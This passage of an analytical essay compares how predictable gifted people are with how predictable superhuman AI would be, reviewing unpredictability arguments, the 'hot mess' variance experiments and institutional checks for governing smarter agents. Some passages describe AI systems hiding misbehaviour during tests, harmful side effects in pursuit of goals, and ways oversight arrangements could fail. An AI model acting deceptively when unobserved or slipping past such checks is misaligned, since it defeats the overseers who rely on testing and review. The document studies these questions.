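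The comparison favours the forecasts for gifted people, because Salganik and colleagues scored the forecasts on new families, while the 18 per cent comes from the same 160 people whose scores were used to set the weights. The outcomes and time spans also differ. Still, the figures are evidence against any claim that gifted people are vastly less predictable than others.

The teams in the contest used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than even the best forecasts were to the truth, and combining them barely improved accuracy. All of the teams did well on many of the same children and badly on the same few. The children who were hardest to predict usually had results far from the average, such as unusually high or low grades. Errors in predicting evictions and layoffs were large for the families that went through one and small for everyone else.

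A forecaster working from general surveys would have the same trouble with the profoundly gifted. Among 4,242 families, the expected number of children in the top 1 in 10,000 is 0.4. Such data probably include no child this gifted, so a model built on them would have to extrapolate from other children. Lundberg and colleagues would call the resulting mistakes learning error, since more cases would reduce them. Very gifted people can therefore be harder to predict in practice because they are rare, even if their lives depend no more on chance than other people's.

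### Studies across the whole range of ability

Several studies cover the whole range of ability with much larger samples. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) combines four representative studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest of which began in 1957. Higher ability in youth was linked to better results on most occupational, educational, health and social outcomes. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variance on average, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing for a curved relationship added only 0.1 percentage points on average, and the researchers found no threshold beyond which more ability stopped helping.

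How much these results rule out depends on where the supposed threshold lies. Suppose ability would explain a quarter of the variance in an outcome if its benefits never stopped. If the benefits in fact stopped at an IQ of 100, allowing for the bend would raise the variance explained by about 2.3 percentage points. The gain would be 0.6 points if they stopped at 120 and only 0.1 if they stopped at 130, because so few people score above 130. The results are therefore strong evidence against a threshold at 100 and fairly strong evidence against one at 120, but they could easily miss a complete halt at 130. A sample of 48,558 should contain only about five people in the top 1 in 10,000. SMPY's comparison within the top 1 per cent is better evidence about a threshold at 130.

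Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025), in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*, make a similar objection to the way Brown and colleagues dismissed small bends for depression and well-being. They then looked for bends in two American surveys, with 8,474 and 6,472 participants, and at first seemed to find them for depression and distress. But further analysis showed that as intelligence rose, people's answers to individual questions became less closely tied to the condition the questions were supposed to measure. A given score may therefore mean different things for people of different ability, which makes both the bends and the straight lines hard to trust. The weaker link would also make intelligent people's scores noisier, and so harder to predict, even if their mental health were as predictable as anyone else's.

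Earnings avoid this problem, and researchers can use military tests to compare them with ability for whole generations of men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used records of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Ability rose strongly with wages over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at roughly one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament have nothing to do with their cognitive ability.

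In Sweden, ability helped predict who would earn well but not which of the well-paid would become rich. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected this because they thought family background and accumulated advantages matter more at the top. A larger role for chance at the top could also explain the pattern.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau in Finnish records, using a similar conscript test and the same ages and method as the Swedish study. Average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale, and 29 per cent of the highest-earning 1 per cent of men had scored in the top band of the test. The Finnish data replace the very highest wages with a typical figure for top earners, but this would tend to flatten the curve rather than steepen it. Terviö's note is a first draft and does not explain why the two countries differ, so the Swedish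 plateau is a poor basis for any general rule.

Both analyses estimate a man's ability from his earnings, but a forecaster needs to predict earnings from ability. Terviö provides some evidence on this. Men in the top 1 per cent on the ability test were among the top 1 per cent of all Finnish wage earners in 11 per cent of the years between ages 35 and 45. (The wage earners include women and people of all ages, so the usual rate for men of 35 to 45 would be above 1 per cent.) Great ability makes very high pay far more likely but still improbable, so in this case, too, it increases the uncertainty about whether a man will earn that much. Terviö reports average earnings at each level of ability but not how much earnings vary around the average, which we would need to know to test whether their spread really grows with ability.

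### Child stars and adult champions

A review in *Science* appears to show that early promise predicts almost nothing about the highest achievement. For *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. They conclude that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 per cent never did so as adults, and 72 per cent of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. The top ten chess players under fourteen and the top ten adults are nearly 90 per cent different people. Children in the top 1 per cent of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different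 people.

These percentages need careful reading. Güllich and colleagues calculate the overlap as

overlap = P ÷ (1 + P × (1 − R) ÷ R)

where P is the share of early stars who become adult stars and R is the share of adult stars who had been early stars. The result is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. When one group is much larger than the other, the overlap has to be small. The top 5 per cent of earners are five times as numerous as the top 1 per cent in ability, so the figure for those two groups would behave as follows:

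| Share of the ablest 1% who become top earners | Compared with the usual rate | Reported as "different people" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The same | 99% |
| 25% | 5 times | 96% |
| 50% | 10 times | 91% |
| 100% | 20 times | 80% |

Even if every gifted child became a top earner, the two groups would still be 80 per cent different. The reported 99 per cent doesn't describe any one population, because Güllich and colleagues took P from SMPY and R from a separate set of nearly 3.9 million people. If it did, it would imply that ability hardly matters for high pay.

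They also report that, in countries with good records, the odds of reaching a senior international championship were about 49 times as high for athletes who had reached a junior one. This is consistent with the finding that most adult internationals were not junior stars, because junior stars are so scarce. For example, among roughly 105,000 young athletes, 1,000 might be junior internationals, of whom 180 go on to compete internationally as adults. If 1 in 225 of the remaining 104,000 also do so, they add about 460 more and make up most of the adult internationals.

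Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among the very best, early and later performance are negatively related. World-class athletes had performed worse in their teens than national-class athletes, and Nobel laureates' early papers had less impact than those of nominees who never won. The world's top three chess players of the past decade peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. The researchers suggest that the eventual top performers tried several fields, found the one that suited them, learned more flexibly and avoided burning out.

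Critics think the way researchers choose elite samples could create this pattern by itself. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that looking only at the elite is enough to reverse the relationship. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which selection alone weakened or reversed the apparent value of early advantages.

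For example, imagine 1,000 young players, of whom 100 are early stars. Twenty of the stars and 45 of the other 900 become excellent adult players, so early stars are four times as likely to succeed. Now suppose a researcher studies only the 145 players who earned a reputation, through either early stardom or adult excellence. Early success appears to be a handicap in this sample, because only 20 per cent of the early stars became excellent adult players, while everyone else had to become one to be included.

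Güllich and colleagues reply that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean could turn a positive relationship into a negative one. They are right about those two effects. Even choosing people strictly by their adult performance would not reverse the relationship if both measures follow bell curves. The relationship reverses only if early success itself helps people get into the sample, as in the example. That seems plausible for Nobel nominees, whose early fame may have helped get them nominated, and for athletes whose junior results won them places in national squads. It is harder to see how it would apply to a chess ranking, but the chess comparison involves only 24 players. If their ratings at fourteen typically varied by 100 points, chance would produce a gap of 62 or more about one time in seven.

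In the preprint, the size of the effect depends heavily on who remains in a sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection could therefore explain much of the negative relationship, though not necessarily all of it. The dispute matters less for forecasting a child's life, because nobody knows in advance which children will join the adult elite. Early top performers are still more likely than other children to reach the top, though most of them won't.

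## Whether smarter machines should be harder to predict

Forecasts of how far profoundly gifted people will go in education seem to be about as accurate as forecasts for anyone else. Most arguments about machines far more intelligent than any human draw instead on chess programs, logic or the mistakes of language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, building on an idea from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, expects that people will be able to predict that such machines will succeed, but not what they will do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects unpredictability to limit every attempt to make them safe. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, expects machines to act less consistently as they become more intelligent.

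### Stockfish's moves and Stockfish's victories

Stockfish 17 is a chess program that is much stronger than any human player. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that nobody could predict Stockfish's moves without being at least as good at chess, but anyone could predict that it would beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as machines acting in the wider world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict exactly what they do, but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

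Vinge had been gloomier. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes a 1993 paper in which Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what technology might do. Yudkowsky's addition was that an observer who cannot see the path may still know the destination. The full argument runs like this:

1. The machine is better than the observer at getting results in some domain.
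2. An observer who could foresee all of its choices could make the same choices, and would then be just as good.
3. So the observer cannot foresee all of its choices.
4. The observer knows what result the machine is aiming for.
5. In this domain, skill mostly decides the result.
6. So the observer can predict the result.

Chess satisfies premise 5 very well. The Elo system, which rates players by their results, converts a gap in rating into an expected score:

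expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Ignoring draws, the result of a chess game between equally rated players has 1 bit of uncertainty. A player rated 400 points higher wins 91 per cent of the time, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.44 bits, and one rated 800 points higher wins 99 per cent of the time, which reduces it to 0.08 bits. A surprising move by the chess engine Stockfish should make a spectator more confident that it will win, because the move probably has a merit the spectator has missed, whereas a beginner's surprising move is more likely to be a blunder.

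Skill matters less in some other domains. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and some of the uncertainty begins at the scale of atoms, where intelligence cannot remove it. A superintelligence betting on whether it will rain on a particular day next year would do little better than someone with an almanac. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make a machine's success at persuasion or politics less certain than its success at chess.

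Premise 4 is also easy to satisfy in chess, because Stockfish's programmers chose its goal. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people could predict much about a world run by superintelligences if they worked out what values the machines' creators would have. His argument assumes the machines would end up with the values their creators intended. An observer who doesn't know a machine's goal might still expect it to gather energy and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal, but this forecast doesn't cover what the machine would do with them.

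### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, even when its goals are known. His proof is close to the first three steps of Yudkowsky's argument. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

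The proof rules out only perfect prediction. A beginner can't foresee most of Stockfish's moves but can be fairly sure that it will recapture a queen. Someone could also predict 95 per cent of a machine's decisions without being as intelligent as the machine. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than random. He also cites Rice's theorem from computer science, which means that no single method can determine how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs.

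A predictor can also use other machines. Someone with a second copy of Stockfish, running in exactly the same way, could predict every move without understanding any of them. Other AI systems may help too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a forecasting tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on less traditional ones. Predicting a more capable machine's next action would be very untraditional. Yampolskiy's proof would also apply to these AI systems if they were less intelligent than the machine they were predicting.

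His more important claim, which concerns safety, is that most of the many ways to reach any goal have bad side effects. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to shorten its waiting list. The machine might schedule operations better, or it might remove patients who are slow to answer letters. A forecaster who predicted a shorter list would be right in both cases but would not have predicted which method the machine used, which is what matters for safety. Safety measures that depend on listing in advance what a machine might do have the same weakness. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who argues that the law will struggle to deter harms that nobody can foresee.

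Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. The same is true of surgeons and bridges, so the practical question is how quickly predictions get worse as machines improve. He suggests as a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the machine, but he gives no measurements to support this.

### The hot mess theory

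Yudkowsky's argument depends on the machine pursuing its goal efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein questioned this in a 2023 essay. He thought that many fears about superintelligence assumed it would be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are rarely pursuing another goal, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what they do. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal severely constrains a system, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. His hypothesis, which he called the hot mess theory, is that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

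To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning and who had doctorates or were studying for them. Four of them drew up lists totalling 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He did not tell them the hypothesis, and he gave each rater the entities in a random order.

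Within each broad category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. They also judged machine-learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if it helps its members survive and reproduce.

He called the survey a pilot and listed several problems with it. The most serious is that raters may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people can explain less of what it does. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Using separate raters stopped any one person from linking the two qualities, but it could not remove the effect of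 a shared stereotype, such as the eccentric genius.

The evidence about people is especially thin. The person who listed the humans did not want to name anyone unusually stupid, so the list included only people of about average intelligence or above. Sohl-Dickstein publicly named only one of them, Elon Musk. All of them were famous, and newspapers report the contradictions of famous people more often than those of other people.

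The question about coherence also combined having a single goal with not undermining one's own goals. In a discussion of a later paper on the same theory, one commenter noted that an agent may have many complicated goals without undermining any of them. A gifted person who is a chemist, a parent and a violinist would score badly on having a single goal, but perhaps very well on getting things done. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong post, calls the essay reasonable and written in good faith but finds its arguments too weak for its conclusions.

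Even if the theory is right, a less coherent machine could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests calculating an agent's effective capability by multiplying its capability by the fraction it applies coherently. A machine with a capability of 40 that is 50 per cent coherent would then have an effective capability of 20, compared with 8 for a machine with a capability of 10 that is 80 per cent coherent. For this reason, a reply on the Alignment Forum to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that people should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings rather than how coherent it is.

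### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

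For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and four imaginary models each answer it twice:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 104, 116 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| D | 98, 106 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

If D is an improved version of C, error-incoherence has tripled even though the model is better in every respect. D's answers also vary less than C's, so they are easier to predict. Variance is a better guide than error-incoherence to how uncertain a model's next answer is, because error-incoherence describes what kind of mistakes the model makes.

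Variance is also different from the unpredictability that Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy discuss. A copy of Stockfish that always played the same move in the same position would have no variance, but its moves would still surprise a human opponent, because the opponent lacks knowledge that a stronger player would have. This lack of knowledge resembles what Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. Variance between repeated runs of a language model is closer to their irreducible error, because it remains even when an observer knows everything about the question and has seen the model answer it before.

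### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every kind of task where the team could measure it. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the team also compared each model's answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

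As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and held steady or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

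Averaging several answers reduces the variance. The team collected 320 answers to each science question from one of the OpenAI models and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. If model D in the table averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its error from 20 to 8, but its bias would not change. Averaging works for questions but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

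Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an exception for systems that developers train towards a badly chosen goal. Bias could then come to account for most of the remaining error, because a better model would pursue that goal more reliably.

### Objections to the experiments

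The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, nearly all of its small error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that the model wouldn't pursue harmful goals. One of the researchers replied that any unintended goals such a model had would at least be inconsistent from one copy or moment to the next. They also agreed that their wording had caused confusion, so they now write "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

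RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of its experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The researchers answered that two of their three main comparisons showed incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. But one of those was Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which did not measure errors, and the other used small models built for the experiment. RobertM is right that the evidence on size is mixed, though the link between incoherence and longer reasoning is much stronger. In their revised summary, the researchers describe the relationship between incoherence and size as inconsistent.

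*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of that link. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two plausible answers to a question, while a long one could support several. The variety would then come from the question rather than the model. This is a good objection to using the link to draw conclusions about how models work, but it matters less for forecasting, since long reasoning would still predict varied answers.

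High variance may have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. Its author expects forgotten instructions to be the most common cause in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision and checking whether the mistake disappears. If it does, much of the variance comes from a fault that engineers could reduce.

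Randomness can also be a sign of skill. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's play. Good poker players bluff unpredictably because opponents would exploit a pattern, so their winnings over a year are easier to predict than their individual bets.

The most serious limitation is that the experiments needed questions with known right answers. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested, and pursued some other goal the rest of the time, would look harmless in such data. The researchers say that such a deceptive model would count as a case of bias, which is true by their definition, but they could measure the bias only if they saw the model misbehave.

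### What gifted people's lives suggest

Yudkowsky's argument fits the lives of the profoundly gifted best when the goal was well within their reach. Predicting that they would earn bachelor's degrees was rather like predicting that Stockfish would beat an amateur, but predicting whether they would earn doctorates was close to a coin toss. Similarly, we should expect even a very capable machine to succeed reliably at tasks far below its limits but not at tasks close to them.

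William Sidis's life illustrates what happens without premise 4, because Daniel Comstock knew the boy's ability but not his aims when he made his forecast. The long-term studies do not test whether a superior player's moves can be predicted.

The human data on education do not support Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but they measure levels of achievement, and Yampolskiy is writing about acts. Theodore Hall's spying at Los Alamos is a closer example. However, the laboratory also failed to foresee the spying of David Greenglass, a machinist, so an act need not be clever to be hard to predict.

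The hot mess theory fits people poorly. Gifted people's interests stayed fairly stable into adulthood. Higher ability was associated with better results in most areas of life and, in Norway, with fewer mental disorders. These are only indirect measures of coherence, since someone can have a good job and a steady interest in physics while constantly breaking promises. But if intelligence made people much more likely to undermine themselves, we would expect smarter people to do worse in education, work and health.

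### How far forecasters missed

People have also been forecasting AI itself, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions and other people's against about 18 months of progress:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
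| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

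The length of a task here is the time a skilled person would take to do it. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters. He expected models to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came close to that level more than three years early. He gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

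Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or economic output by now. Those quantities usually change slowly, so a forecast of little change is likely to be right. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Todd notes that the scenario still underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

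The five misses in the table are not independent evidence, because faster progress than expected would make all of those forecasts too low at once. Still, they are large, and they concern level, which was the easier thing to predict about gifted people. But the tasks differ, because SMPY's researchers knew how able each child was and asked what the child would achieve, whereas Todd and the others had to guess how able models would be before those models existed.

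For this reason the misses do not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes the machine is superior, but they do make it harder to apply. A forecaster in 2024 who accepted every premise would still have been wrong about mathematics unless they also knew how soon models would become good at it.

The forecasters' misses also do not support Yampolskiy's explanation of unpredictability, since they did not come from the models being too intelligent to understand. Todd blames more ordinary errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not realise that on a typical test, going from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large an advance as going from 10 to 20. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

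The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete is evidence against a strong version of the hot mess theory, in which models become more self-defeating as they become more capable. Such models should have struggled most with long tasks, where early mistakes can ruin later work, but models reached three-hour tasks about eight months before most forecasters expected. The narrower finding about error-incoherence is compatible with this growth, because a model can fail much less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is random.

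### Why models are not like gifted children

Profoundly gifted people have brains built on the same plan as everyone else's, and they differ from other people far less than a superintelligence might. A linear trend that holds for people with IQs from 70 to 160 gives little reason for confidence about anything far more intelligent.

Human abilities also tend to go together, which is why a single test at twelve could predict careers in medicine, law and engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems need not follow this pattern. A model may be superhuman at one task and fail at another that most people find easy, so they reject ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. If they are right, a high score on one test is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a child's, and it is unclear what it would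 mean to plot predictability against "intelligence" for machines.

Gifted children also grow up in families, and most come to want friends, interesting work and a decent income. Forecasters routinely rely on these common motives but seldom mention them. A model's aims depend on how its developers trained it, and two equally capable models could have very different aims. SMPY could observe the same participants at 13, 33 and 50, but developers may replace a model within months, long before anyone could assemble a comparable record.

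Machines are easier to study in other respects, because a developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with a person. If the model never takes a certain harmful action in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate in situations like those is probably below 1 in 1,000. SMPY and Duke together followed too few people to rule out a rate several times higher. Developers can also change one detail of the situation and run it again. If we could do that with people, it would settle many of the arguments about why Sidis and Wiener turned out differently.

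The same copying makes mistakes more serious. If a model makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a million copies doing 100 tasks a day each would make 100,000 mistakes a day. The copies also share the same bias, so averaging their answers doesn't remove it, whereas human errors partly cancel out because a thousand doctors have different teachers and different blind spots.

Retraining can make a model easier or harder to predict. A developer who finds an unwanted behavior can try to train it away, which no researcher could do to a participant in a long-term study. But the retrained model may behave differently in situations nobody thought to check, so the 3,000 earlier trials are weaker evidence about the new version than about the old one.

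## What human institutions suggest for governing smarter agents

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, managed the scientists who designed the atomic bomb, though he could not have designed it himself. Deans, judges and office managers are often in a similar position. They can't foresee everything a cleverer person will do, but they mostly don't have to, because other arrangements limit the damage when they misjudge someone. The lives described so far show six such arrangements: trust granted in stages, peers of similar ability, results that are easier to check than to produce, divided authority, law, and people's own need for income and standing.

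All six developed among people, who can't copy themselves, think at roughly similar speeds and nearly always have equals somewhere. A machine might differ in all three respects.

### Trust in stages

Terence Tao's schools moved him up one subject at a time, and they could have moved him back. Adult careers are similarly gradual. A doctorate makes someone eligible for a junior post, and good work there may lead to tenure, so an employer who misjudges someone usually finds out while the stakes are still low. Los Alamos skipped most of these stages when it hired Theodore Hall at eighteen. Credentials are also narrower evidence than people tend to assume. Nobody could have judged from Theodore Kaczynski's career whether he would send bombs, even though it was a good reason to trust his mathematics.

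A machine could build up a record much faster than a person, since a thousand copies can do as much work in a day as one person does in about four years. But some mistakes take a year to come to light, however many copies are working. Promoting a model is also riskier than promoting a surgeon, because a hospital chain that chose the wrong model would have the same bad head of department in every hospital. Staged trust would still be useful for machines, but the stages would have to depend on elapsed time as well as the amount of work done.

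### Peers and checkable results

The professors at William Sidis's Harvard lecture could tell that he understood four-dimensional geometry. Hall's colleagues, who included some of the best physicists alive, could judge his physics just as well. But as far as anyone knows, none of them realised he was a spy. They had no reason to look into what he did on leave.

A machine with no equal would have only its own copies as peers. If each reviewer misses a tenth of all errors, two who make mistakes independently will both miss only a hundredth, but two copies that overlook the same things will still miss a tenth. For now, rival companies can supply near-equals. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But their models learn from much of the same text, so their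 mistakes probably overlap too.

People can judge some results without being the intellectual equals of whoever produced them. Groves did not have to understand the physics of the plutonium bomb to know that it worked, because he watched one explode in July 1945. Anyone with an ordinary calendar could have checked the perpetual calendar that Sidis patented, but few people could have judged his book on cosmology.

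Checking results should transfer to machines better than the other arrangements, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on its author's motives or intelligence. But a check covers only what the checker thought to look for, and Hall could have passed any inspection of his experiments. Checkers can also fall behind. If a piece of work takes a person eight hours to produce and an hour to check, one checker can supervise eight people. A machine that produced the same work in five minutes would keep twelve checkers busy, and each copy of it would need another twelve.

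### Divided authority

The scientists at Los Alamos built the bomb but had no power to order anyone to drop it. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives the more ordinary example of a brilliant bank analyst who may not sign payments from the treasury account, because someone's ability does not determine what they may authorise.

Groves had also wanted to divide knowledge, but he gave this up to speed up the work, which probably made it easier for Hall to learn what he passed on. Dividing authority also slows work, so people in a hurry tend to give it up.

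Machines would add to this temptation. When work takes a week to prepare, an hour for a manager's approval adds little. If a machine prepares it in one minute, the approval takes up 98 per cent of the total time, and a competitor who skips it will finish much sooner. Dividing authority also protects nobody if both halves go to copies of one model, which is like giving the same person two signatures. It can still work if people hold one half and their employers are willing to wait for them.

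### Law, pay and reputation

The authorities dealt quickly with Sidis, who marched openly in a parade, but they took nearly eighteen years to catch Kaczynski and never charged Hall. James Oleson's high-IQ respondents reported more offences but fewer convictions than his controls. Law restrains very able people mainly because most of them have a lot to lose, so its effect overlaps with that of their need for income and standing.

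This need is probably the least noticed of the six, since it works without anyone enforcing it. Most of the Hunter graduates wanted a good income and their colleagues' respect, and they got both by doing work that other people valued. The people who caused trouble or disappeared often cared less about these things. Hall was not short of money. Kaczynski had given up his salary and his profession years before his first bomb. Sidis wanted only enough to live on, so no university could tempt him back to mathematics.

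A machine doesn't need an income, and a court can't usefully imprison it. A developer could in theory give it something to lose, such as a right to continue running if it behaves well. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposes any such arrangement in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*. He argues that models have no feelings or preferences of their own, and that a model trained to believe it had rights might be impossible to control. Anthropic is uncertain whether its model Claude has interests that matter morally, and thinks this uncertainty calls for caution.

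If Suleyman is right that models want nothing, neither pay nor punishment will influence them, so the law has to target their makers and users, who do fear fines and prison. Lawmakers already take this approach to dangerous products, but it is slow. Codebreakers identified Hall about six years after he first met a Soviet contact, and a machine that works much faster than people could do a great deal in that time.

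### Do groups matter more than intelligence?

Many arguments that AI is dangerous start from the premise that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and conclude that machines more intelligent than humans would come to dominate humans. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejects the premise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of the knowledge other people have accumulated and institutions such as banks that let strangers cooperate.

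Grace also doubts that intelligence brings great power to someone living in the same society as everyone else. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa is not a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. On this view, someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of society's existing technology rather than technology that is twice as good.

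If a machine's power comes mostly from its place in society, people can limit that power by refusing to employ the machine, listen to it, pay it or give it legal rights. A machine whose owner keeps all its earnings has no obvious way to grow rich. It would also be at a disadvantage as an employee, because employers understand its values less well than they understand a person's.

The contrast between Sidis and Norbert Wiener fits this argument. Wiener did his work inside universities, where other mathematicians could use it, while Sidis published a book that hardly anyone read. But they differed in too many other ways for the comparison to provide much evidence.

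The income figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a gap of 30 IQ points may be tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Grace replies that people already differ enormously in ability, noting that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart. By the Elo formula, the worst player should score about one point in every 100,000 games against the best. But most of the rating gap comes from practice, so it is a poor measure of how much people differ in general intelligence.

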